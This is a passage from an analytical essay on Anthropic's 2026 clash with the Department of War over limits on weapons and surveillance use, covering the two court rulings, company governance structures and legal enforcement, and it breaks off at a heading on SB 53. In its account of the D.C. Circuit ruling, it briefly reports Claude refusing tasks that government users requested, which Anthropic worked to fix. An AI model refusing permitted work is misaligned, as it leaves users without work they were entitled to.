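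Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Department-related clients by "50–100 percent". It estimated that its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the most it could have earned from the 2025 agreement. Anthropic had reason to make these estimates large, but the government did not rebut them.

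Most of that loss never happened. On 26 March, District Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the two orders and one of two formal designations. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation, so contractors still could not use Claude on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Department obtains vital AI during a war.

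The government later cited news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave them little weight because by then she had blocked the measures in her case. But the other designation was in force throughout those months, so the reports suggest that Anthropic could afford to lose defence contracts as long as its other customers stayed.

Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel supply but never did. The threat mattered because a company prepared to lose a customer can normally walk away, and invoking the Act would have removed that option. The limits on military work existed only in contracts, so the Department would not have needed a new model to escape them. Trump also warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the six-month phase-out, so for a time the government was both excluding the company and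 demanding its services.

### Suppliers that accepted "any lawful use"

OpenAI accepted the term on 27 February, with the technical controls and contract clauses already described. Its weapons clause only follows law and policy, but its surveillance clause, as amended on 2 March, arguably goes further than the law on purchased data.

This amendment makes the Department's position harder to defend. On the day OpenAI announced it, Michael signed a memorandum that counted Anthropic's insistence on terms "beyond what is in the law" as a supply chain risk. The Department could answer that OpenAI's clause adds nothing to existing law, but then OpenAI obtained much less than it told the public. Otherwise, the Department has accepted at least one restriction stricter than the law.

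Other companies also offered to supply the Department. Hegseth's January order gave officials until early July to put the term into every AI contract, so the eight companies named in the Department's 1 May announcement on classified networks presumably accepted it, with or without conditions like OpenAI's.

Some employees of rival firms OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and four technology trade associations filed another. But each supplier that accepted the term made it easier for the Department to do without Anthropic. Once others had accepted it, Anthropic's refusal could keep Claude out of the two uses but could not prevent them.

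### The California ruling

The two designations rested on different statutes. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Congress wrote the narrower statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, for the Department, while 41 U.S.C. § 4713 applies across federal procurement. Challenges under § 4713 must go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two places.

Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, "or otherwise subvert" it. On 27 August, Lin ruled that this covers hidden attacks, not a supplier's open insistence on a contract term. She wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary because it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

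She also found that the Department had skipped required steps. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters did not discuss them. The Department's rules call for a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company he was assessing.

The constitutional part of the ruling matters more for other companies. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin found for Anthropic at every step. The limits had been in place for two years, but no one recorded a supply chain concern until after the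 dispute reached the press. Michael's memorandum complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Part of this reasoning is open to question. Lin read a government filing as conceding that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the Department's terms, which suggested that the contract dispute was not the real cause. But Hegseth's ultimatum on 24 February had offered that escape, two days before Amodei publicly refused. The Department seems to have both wanted the contract term and resented the criticism. The ultimatum is good evidence that it wanted the term. The breadth of what followed is good evidence of resentment, since changing a contract clause did not require stopping a caterer from using Claude.

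Lin set aside the § 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which the government no longer defended. She also found that most of the agencies had acted unlawfully in carrying out Trump's order. But she did not require anyone to buy Claude, and she wrote that the Department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the court's opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

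Congress worded § 4713 more broadly than § 3252. The risk can come from "any person", not only an adversary, and the list of what that person might do ends with "or otherwise manipulate" where § 3252 has "subvert". The majority read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive. On that reading, the Department only had to show that Anthropic might make Claude work differently from how the Department needed, not that the company was hostile or planned sabotage.

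Katsas found "ample support" for that concern. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, these restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. Lin had found little support for the concern in what appear to be the same events. In her account, the refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Anthropic worked to fix them, and the dispute over the operation was a single question from one executive.

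The statute partly supports each side. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, introducing unwanted functions, which suggests that the others need no malice. But lawyers often interpret a general term at the end of a list, here "manipulate", in light of the items before it. Those items are sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted functions and extracting data, which a supplier would normally do without the customer's knowledge. If "manipulate" also covers a restriction that the customer has read and signed, it could cover almost any product whose maker limits what it does.

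Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, she had called Hegseth's decision "spectacular" overreach at the oral argument in May, while Rao described the model as "a fundamental black box".

| | § 3252, Northern District of California | § 4713, D.C. Circuit |
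|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Catch-all wording | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Bad motive | Needed | Not needed |
| Free speech | Retaliation for public criticism | Lawful response to refusal of an essential term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Inadequate | Adequate |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

### Why both rulings can stand

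The rulings disagree in spirit but do not formally conflict. The statutes are worded differently, which explains much of the disagreement, and the two courts reviewed different actions. Lin judged the president's order, Hegseth's post and the ban on commercial dealings together, including the insults they contained. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the decision to exclude Claude from the Department's own supply chain, which looks much more like an ordinary purchasing choice.

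Lin and Katsas also described the speech differently. Lin treated Anthropic's public explanation of its limits as the protected speech. Katsas asked whether the Department had punished the company for supporting AI regulation, and concluded that it had acted because Anthropic would not "assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential". A company's refusal to sign is hard to separate in practice from its public defence of that refusal, and the outcome of a future case may depend on which one the judge thinks the government was reacting to.

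Section 4713 lets an agency delay notifying a supplier if national security requires urgent action, provided that it hears the supplier afterwards. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Department reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on 3 June. The majority thought this fair. Lin, applying the Constitution to the other designation, saw no urgency that could excuse acting before giving notice. The Department's decision to keep using Claude for up to six months makes her view more convincing.

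Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing, either by the same panel or by the full D.C. Circuit. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but Henderson's dissent and the breadth of the majority's reading make a rehearing more likely.

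### Whether the military could simply buy elsewhere

The government has a serious argument apart from the insults. A military plans operations around its tools, so a tool that may refuse a lawful task at a bad moment is dangerous even if its maker means well. Commanders cannot test for every refusal in advance. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief on the government's side. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but said it could not expect to become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". In its own brief, quoted by Law & Crime, the government argued that courts should defer most of all to predictions about national security. The majority agreed that weighing such risks was a job for the president and the Secretary of War.

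Anthropic replied that the Department could buy from someone else, and rivals were ready to take the work. If a supplier's terms make its product unsuitable, a customer can stop buying it without declaring the supplier a security risk.

The reply is right about direct purchases, but Claude also reached the Department inside other companies' products. The government told Lin that its normal purchasing powers were not enough to deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. She noted that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memorandum, and cited a rule that keeps contractors from hiring firms the government has barred. But that rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf items, and a contractor might argue that Claude is one. The government's point about subcontractors is therefore stronger than Lin allowed. It could justify a clause telling contractors not to use Claude in defence work, which is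 roughly what the surviving designation achieves, but it doesn't justify the label or the attempt to cut Anthropic off from civilian agencies and private customers.

The government's later conduct also weakens its claim that it could not rely on Anthropic. In April, Anthropic gave government partners access to Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. Senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, had begun deploying the model. When the government badly wants a company's product, the company has some protection beyond what the courts provide.

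### What a company now risks by keeping a limit

Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Department can exclude a company from its contracts and subcontracts for refusing a term, without evidence that the company intends any harm. That court hears every challenge under § 4713, so its reading governs all such cases unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. Lin's ruling offers protection against punishment that goes beyond procurement and is tied to a company's public statements. If an administration used § 4713, avoided insults and wrote down its reasons before announcing its decision, a company would have much less evidence to show a judge.

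Technical controls now also carry a legal risk, because the majority treated the restrictions trained into Claude as part of the evidence against Anthropic. A purely contractual limit might be easier to defend in court, though the majority also relied on the contract dispute. OpenAI faces this risk too, because its safeguards can block the Department's requests. The government also conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Accepting the term makes a designation less likely, but the Department can still issue one.

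Trade associations representing other suppliers have raised concerns. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) argued that the government's contradictory statements had burdened the whole technology sector with compliance work. After the September ruling, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that contractors now faced more uncertainty about what counts as a supply chain risk. These groups represent companies that want government business, which gives them an interest in narrow rules but also makes their worry informative. Suppliers that don't know which requests they can safely refuse will probably refuse fewer of them.

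The two rulings can be expressed in the earlier incentive model by splitting the penalty for keeping a promise into two parts:

*P* = *A* + *s* × *B*

where

- *A* is the loss from measures that courts allow, such as exclusion from defence contracts;
- *B* is a year's loss from measures that courts will eventually stop;
- *s* is the share of *B* that the company suffers before they do.

Suppose, with invented figures, that *A* is $150 million and *B* is $2 billion. If a judge steps in after one month, *s* is 1/12 and the penalty is about $317 million. If the judge takes a year, the penalty is $2.15 billion. In the earlier example, the company stood to gain $200 million by dropping its limit and to lose $360 million in trust. It would therefore keep the limit only if its leaders' convictions and the risk of losing staff were together worth more than about $157 million with an injunction after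 one month, or nearly $2 billion with one after a year.

Anthropic got its injunction in four weeks. Even a complete win in the D.C. Circuit would not reduce *A* to zero, because the Department may always choose another supplier. How much that matters depends on the company's other business. Anthropic had enough commercial customers to keep growing while one designation was in force. A smaller developer that sold mainly to defence contractors could lose most of its income on the day its designation was announced, and might go out of business before the court ruled.

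## Company structures that could bind leaders

A limit can also end without any pressure from a government. If Anthropic's leaders decided in 2027 that Claude was ready for fully autonomous weapons, under the usage policy they could act on that view the same day. Whether anyone else at the company could stop them depends on who elects and can remove the directors, and which decisions need another person's consent. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unusual arrangements for this, but they designed them mainly to govern how they build and release powerful models, and the arrangements cover weapons and surveillance contracts only indirectly.

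### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh other interests as well as their shareholders' money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, lists two: the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

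This status makes it easier for directors to turn down profitable work, as Amodei did in February 2026, because they can tell shareholders that profit was never their only duty. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less for this reason.

But the status doesn't oblige directors to refuse any particular use. The stated purpose mentions neither weapons nor surveillance, and a board could sincerely conclude that arming democracies benefits humanity. Delaware courts defer to directors who weigh the interests in good faith. Only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over the directors' decision, so a person the government watched using Claude could not. Under Delaware law, shareholders can also give up the status by an ordinary majority vote, unless the company's charter requires a larger one.

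Anthropic has promised to report every year on how well it serves its purpose. In the foreword to the *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The company chose the goals and graded itself on them, although its trustees wrote a closing commentary. One goal is that AI strengthens democracy and global stability, which people could cite to argue for or against supplying an army. The report would be a natural place to list exceptions to the usage policy, but Anthropic has not committed to publishing them.

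### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Two groups choose Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four and can remove them. The seven co-founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, which is enough to elect the other three.

The founders' share protects Anthropic's limits from investors who might prefer the revenue from lifting them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Amazon and Google have even less say because their shares carry no general vote, although Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that they own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company.

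The share does not restrain the founders themselves. If most of them can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. It disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that the board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. New shareholders would need years to replace the shareholder-elected directors, so a limit that the last founders left in place would have some protection from a sudden change of ownership.

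The trust is meant to be the independent check, but it has no direct control over usage restrictions. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If Amodei lifted the weapons limit, they could advise against it, or replace the directors they had elected with people who would reverse it. Replacing directors is a strong power, but it is slow, and the trustees would first have to learn that the limit had been lifted.

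Anthropic has to notify the trust before it takes certain steps. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), the company's charter shortly before the listing required notice before Anthropic transferred a sufficiently capable model, for example, or before a majority of its shares changed hands. The post lists no such duty for adopting a new usage policy or granting a customer an exception. The trust may have further powers that outsiders can't assess. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reported on 22 October that the trust can block major decisions under undisclosed terms.

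The trust's majority on the board has also been weaker in practice than on paper. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and loops notes that the trustees had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors on each side, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. If the board had split evenly over weapons that autumn, Amodei could have voted as a director and then broken the tie as chief executive.

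Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, and they choose new trustees by majority vote. They must first notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei. Zinner mentions no committee veto, but people the trust is supposed to oversee learn of its choices in advance. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law calls relying on five people in this way "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

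In October 2026 there were four trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

Fontaine and Stubbs are well qualified to judge a question about weapons, but they wouldn't necessarily say no. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

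Outsiders disagree about how easily the company could remove the trust's power. Before the listing, loops found that converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent and a supermajority of several classes of shareholder. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the new filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive special shares that vote only on a few matters. If Mowshowitz is right, Amodei cannot overrule the trust alone, and needing the employees' support is still a real obstacle to dropping either limit, since some of them presumably joined because Anthropic refuses certain work.

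### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's structure gives outsiders more power to object. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes every director of the business, although it owns only 26%. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained conditions before they let the company restructure. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms agreed with California.

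One condition lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee stop OpenAI from releasing a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Another requires directors of the business to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions, so they cannot weigh shareholders' profits. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the original restructuring plan, considers this requirement the most important of the 20 concessions. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, have to balance their company's mission with shareholders' profits.

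OpenAI would also find it hard to weaken these arrangements quietly. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* explains that before anyone restricts the foundation's governance rights, the foundation must give 21 days' notice to the attorneys general, who can go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions. Nobody outside Anthropic has a comparable role in protecting its trust.

The committee's clearest power is over releases, but OpenAI's Pentagon agreement was a sale of access to models, and a model that is safe to release can still be put to a use that OpenAI once ruled out. To intervene, the committee would have to treat the contract as a safety and security matter. It could probably do so if an unreliable model controlled a weapon. Surveillance of Americans is harder to treat that way, because the system might work exactly as designed.

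Critics also doubt that the foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Many people sit on both the foundation's board and the company's. The Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required that, within a year, at least two foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, not sit on the company's board. The chair, Zico Kolter, is not on the company's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings only as a nonvoting observer. Inside the business, an advisory group assesses each model's risks, but the chief executive or someone he designates ultimately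 decides whether the model is safe to release.

OpenAI's history supports the critics. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, which it had the legal right to do. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and four days later Altman was back. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about safety, so the episode did not test whether a board could use its powers to enforce safety. It did show that a legal right is of little use to directors if staff and investors can make the company unworkable.

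### Ethics boards, shareholders and staff

Some companies have given outsiders an advisory role but no vote. Axon's ethics board wrote the 2019 condition on face recognition, and the company accepted it. Three years later, a majority of the board advised against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced plans for such drones anyway. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, including its chair, Barry Friedman, and Axon paused the project. The advisers' only real power was to embarrass the company by resigning, and they could use it only once. When Axon returned to face recognition in 2025, Friedman could only ask for the evidence from outside.

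An ethics board can consider usage restrictions if the company asks it to, so its reach could be wider than that of Anthropic's trust. But the company decides what to ask, whether to follow the advice and whether to keep the board. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, after employees objected to one of the members.

Shareholders can raise the subject of weapons and surveillance use by putting a resolution to a vote. In May 2019 Amazon's shareholders voted on a proposal to stop selling Rekognition to governments, and only about 2% of the votes supported it. A milder proposal, for an independent study of the risks, got a little over a quarter. Resolutions like these are usually advisory, so even a majority would not have bound Amazon. A large minority can still worry a board. Amazon paused sales to police the following year, although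 the protests of June 2020 are a likelier cause. At Anthropic the founders can defeat any ordinary shareholder resolution on their own.

Staff have no formal power but have had more influence than either group. Google's employees got the company to leave Project Maven in 2018, and the pledge that followed lasted until 2025. In late February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their leaders to refuse the same two uses that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI still announced its Pentagon agreement on 27 February. Three days later, amid criticism from many directions, it obtained stronger wording on surveillance. Outsiders can't tell how much its staff contributed to that change.

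Employees are hard to ignore because they can leave and often learn of a change before the public does. But they may not know about a classified contract, and a company can fire the organisers, as Microsoft did. Employees also don't always side with the people trying to restrain a company's leaders. When OpenAI's board fired the chief executive in 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, which helped bring him back.

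### Procedures that target the condition itself

If directors, trustees and employees all approve of loosening a restriction, nothing described so far would require them to explain why. A company could write the procedure for changing a restriction into the restriction itself. That procedure could include six measures, each of which would have dealt with a problem that arose in an earlier case.

| Device | What the company would do | The problem it addresses |
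|---|---|---|
| Published threshold and test | State the required error rate, and how to measure it, before a customer asks | Axon called face recognition "significantly more accurate" but gave no figures |
| Outside judge | Let people it cannot dismiss decide whether the threshold has been met | Anthropic's leaders judge the reliability of their own product |
| Advance notice | Announce a loosening before it takes effect | OpenAI and Google deleted limits, and journalists found out |
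| Public record | List every change, and every exception by category | A lawsuit revealed what Anthropic had allowed the Department |
| Consent for loosening | Require a supermajority or the trustees' agreement | Google needed nobody's permission to drop its pledge |
| Waiting period | Delay any loosening for a fixed time | Hegseth gave Amodei three days |

These devices need to be in a document that leaders can't rewrite on their own. The charter, the founding document that a company files with the state, would be a better place than the usage policy, which Anthropic can update at will. Delaware law allows a charter to require an unusually large vote for a particular decision, or the consent of the holder of one class of shares. If the trust's share carried a veto over loosening the two limits, the trustees could go to court to stop a chief executive who ignored the veto.

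The size of the required majority matters a good deal at Anthropic. Requiring a simple majority of shareholder votes would add no protection, because the founders' share alone carries 50.1% of them. A two-thirds rule would require the founders to find another 16.6 percentage points, about a third of the remaining votes, some of which they also own. On the board, requiring five votes out of seven would mean that at least two trust-elected directors had to agree, if all the seats were filled. Requiring the trustees' consent would be simpler and wouldn't depend on who owns the shares.

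Anthropic had a convenient chance to add such a veto when it rewrote its charter for the stock market listing. The governance summary at the front of its October filing doesn't mention weapons or surveillance.

### A redrafted weapons restriction

The text below illustrates how Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons might look with all six devices. The wording and numbers are invented, except for the error rate, which comes from the earlier example of a strict test.

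1. **Rule.** Anthropic will not supply a model for a weapon that selects and engages targets with no human taking part in the decision, unless it has issued a permit under this procedure.
2. **Threshold.** A permit covers one version of a model, in one type of weapon, in stated conditions. Tests must show with 95% confidence that the weapon makes fewer than one serious error, such as attacking a civilian, in 100,000 engagements. Live trials must confirm that the simulations are realistic.
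3. **Oversight.** Two named officers in separate chains of command must each be able to call off the whole deployment.
4. **Judge.** Three testers decide whether the weapon meets the threshold and the oversight rule. The trustees appoint them for a fixed term, and Anthropic cannot dismiss them.
5. **Consent and delay.** Four of the five trustees must agree to the permit. Anthropic then publishes the testers' finding and waits 180 days before supplying the model.
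6. **Emergency.** Four trustees may shorten the wait to 72 hours. An emergency permit lasts 60 days, Anthropic cannot renew it without the full wait, and the company gives away any profit from it.
7. **Record.** Anthropic publishes each permit, refusal and emergency within 30 days, by category of use and without operational details.
8. **Lapse.** A permit ends when the model changes, when either officer loses the power to call off the deployment, or when errors in the field exceed the threshold.
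9. **Changes.** The board may tighten these rules at any time. Loosening them takes the same consent and delay as a permit. Anyone who receives the model's weights must accept the same rules.

The redraft settles some of what Amodei left open in February 2026. It sets a numerical standard for reliability, restores the restriction if the weapon gets worse, and requires oversight however good the model becomes. An adversary's new weapon would not be enough to end the limit, because the procedure does not make it a ground for a permit.

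With one trustee's seat empty, as in October 2026, the limit would be harder to loosen because all four remaining trustees would have to agree. The empty seat on Anthropic's board had the opposite effect and strengthened the chief executive.

Classified use would make it harder to judge the systems and to keep a public record. The testers would need security clearances, so an administration that disliked their standards could keep them out. Under this draft, Anthropic could not issue a permit without the testers' finding, so the ban would stay in force. The government's only gain from refusing clearances would be a reason to buy from another company. The public record is easier to defend, because an entry such as "target selection for air defence" would reveal little to an enemy. If officials insisted that even the category was secret, Anthropic would have to decline the work.

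No procedure inside Anthropic can detect what the Department does with a model it already has, so an officer could connect Claude Gov to a weapon without asking for a permit. The redraft controls only what Anthropic agrees to, and would need hosting arrangements like OpenAI's to control how the customer uses the model.

Suppose swarms of drones are attacking American ships faster than crews can respond, and the navy asks for a model that can fire by itself. If the weapon has already passed its tests, the trustees can approve it in three days. If nobody has tested it, the emergency clause doesn't help, because it shortens the wait without changing the threshold. Officers would object that sailors could die while testers ran about 300,000 trials, and they might be right about that weapon. A narrower class of permit, for weapons that fire only at unmanned craft in open sea, could reasonably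 have a looser threshold, since an error there is less likely to kill a civilian. Anthropic would have to define that class in advance, because leaders who created one during a crisis would set its threshold under the pressure of the emergency.

The US government could also use the Defense Production Act to compel supply. A charter can't override a federal statute, so the limit would not hold against such an order. But Anthropic would not have agreed to it, and if secrecy law allowed, the company could say publicly that it had been compelled.

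The redraft is less secure against a change of control. When the founders eventually leave, a clause in the charter would still bind whoever follows them. But the trustees choose their own successors, and over ten years five people with different views could take over without breaking any rule. A large enough coalition of shareholders might also remove the trust's powers, if Mowshowitz is right about the founders and the employees. Reuters reports that Anthropic has planned for the trust's special share passing to someone with no commitment to its mission. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit, but those don't mention weapons, so they wouldn't protect this limit.

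Anthropic could make the limit more durable by requiring an employee vote to loosen it, as it already does for a few other matters. Loosening the limit would then require the founders, the trustees and a majority of the staff to change their minds. Even so, a would-be buyer could hire the researchers instead of buying the company, and would then not be bound by its charter.

### Objections to binding rules

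Making a rule hard to change also makes its mistakes hard to fix. It would have made no sense to consult four trustees and wait six months before fixing Anthropic's overbroad 2024 ban on campaigning. The best response is to bind very little. The procedure could cover only the two limits that Anthropic calls red lines, and only changes that loosen them. The rest of the usage policy would stay as flexible as it is now.

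That distinction can blur because one edit can tighten a rule in some respects and loosen it in others, as Anthropic's 2025 rewrite of its weapons rule did. The delay rule could treat any edit as a loosening if it permits something the old text prohibited, and let the outside testers or another neutral person settle disputes. Some harmless corrections would then take six months, but that delay seems acceptable for a policy only two sentences long.

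Binding rules may also lead companies to promise little or nothing, because a chief executive who knows that a promise can't be undone will make fewer of them or word them so vaguely that they never apply. Rivals who watched Anthropic lose a large customer already have a reason to keep their policies loose. This effect on promises is the most serious objection to binding rules, because even informal promises have some value. Anthropic's leaders kept its two limits in February 2026 even though those limits had no special protection.

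Demanding this procedure for every promise would therefore be a mistake. A company could say which of its restrictions are binding and which are only current policy, so that customers, staff and legislators would know how far to rely on each. If it declined to bind itself even on the uses it described as red lines, that would be worth knowing, because binding commitments mostly burden companies that expect to change their minds.

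Approval requirements can also become a formality. Anthropic's board had to approve the new Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and it approved a version without the promise to pause, though the requirement may have helped ensure that the company explained itself. Trustees could approve changes just as readily, especially if executives supplied all their information. The redraft tries to guard against this by giving the trustees a finding from outside testers and publishing it 180 days before the permit takes effect, while employees and journalists can still object.

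The Department's complaint about "unelected tech executives" would also apply to trustees such as Bernanke and Stubbs, who are unelected too. A veto held by trustees might annoy a defence secretary more than one held by Amodei, because they could not trade it away in a negotiation. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Department could cite such a veto as a reason to exclude the company. Anthropic can fairly answer that the trustees would have no say over the military, only over what one supplier sells. But if several suppliers adopted the same procedure, the armed forces might have no other supplier to turn to, and a few private trustees would in effect be setting national policy on autonomous weapons.

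## Laws that could hold companies and governments to a limit

A law can govern decisions that a company's charter cannot. Companies can face penalties under existing rules against deception if they misdescribe their limits, and California now requires large AI developers to explain why they change their safety frameworks. Congress could also ban certain military uses of AI, whichever company supplied the model, and several members tried to pass such a ban in 2026.

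### Deception law and a policy that can change

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive business practices. To enforce it, the FTC has to show that a company said or left out something likely to mislead a reasonable customer, and that this was material, meaning likely to affect the customer's choice. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Customers can't sue under section 5, but state attorneys general enforce similar state laws, some of which let customers sue.

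Consumer protection law works best against false statements about what a company is already doing. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, whose photo app had told users it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned it on. The FTC alleged that the feature was on by default for most users. Everalbum had to delete the face recognition algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The case is probably the nearest precedent, because it concerned a promise about how a company would use AI. No court or agency appears to have enforced an AI developer's promise to keep its models out of weapons or surveillance.

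A company that drops a limit openly is much harder to challenge legally. If Anthropic announced tomorrow that it was removing its restrictions on weapons, the FTC would have to argue that the old policy had misled people into thinking the restrictions would last. But Anthropic also said in that policy that it would update its rules and might tailor them for governments, and the FTC would have to consider the whole document. A promise can still be deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, but leaders who meant it and later changed their minds have a good defence.

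A company that reserves the right to revise its policies can still face legal action over a revision. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to rent out customers' personal information, then rewrote its privacy policy and rented out information it had already collected, which customers couldn't take back. A change to Claude's limits on weapons or surveillance would differ from that case, because a subscriber who dislikes the change can cancel, and the people a government watches with Claude may never have been customers.

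Statements outside the policy have fewer qualifications. Amodei's promise to CBS not to move on the red lines was unqualified, though he was describing an intention. OpenAI is more exposed to an FTC case because it described a contract that already existed. It told the public that the contract held the Department of War to the laws and policies of February 2026, but the published clauses do not support that claim for human control of weapons. The FTC could bring a case without waiting for OpenAI to change anything. It would still have to show that the claim mattered to customers, and OpenAI could answer that it was only giving its reading of the contract.

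Even a successful case would not restore a limit. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception under section 5. It obtains an order against further misstatements, often for 20 years, and can seek fines if the company violates the order. The president also appoints the FTC's commissioners, who would be unlikely to punish a company for giving the president's Department of War what it had demanded. A state attorney general would be more likely to sue.

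### What investors could sue over

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public makes securities law relevant, and both investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can enforce that law. Before listing, a company files a registration statement. Investors who sue over a false statement in it don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. The legal protection that listed companies normally get for forecasts does not cover an initial offering.

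The SEC has already punished false claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had overstated their use of AI. Neither case involved a promise to refuse particular uses of AI.

Securities law is a poor way to enforce limits on weapons or surveillance, because investors can generally recover only what they lost on their shares. If Anthropic dropped a limit and won a large contract, its share price might well rise. Investors would have a case mainly if a secret exception to a limit became public, customers left and the price fell. They would also need to identify a specific statement that the exception had made false or misleading. Courts often dismiss general declarations of principle as too vague to rely on, and the Supreme Court held in 2024 that investors can't sue over silence alone under the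 SEC's main anti-fraud rule.

A company that wanted investors to be able to hold it to a limit could state in its annual report that, on a given date, no customer had permission to use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its leaders could still change the policy, but they could not then repeat the statement without lying to shareholders, and people would notice if they left it out.

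### What SB 53 covers

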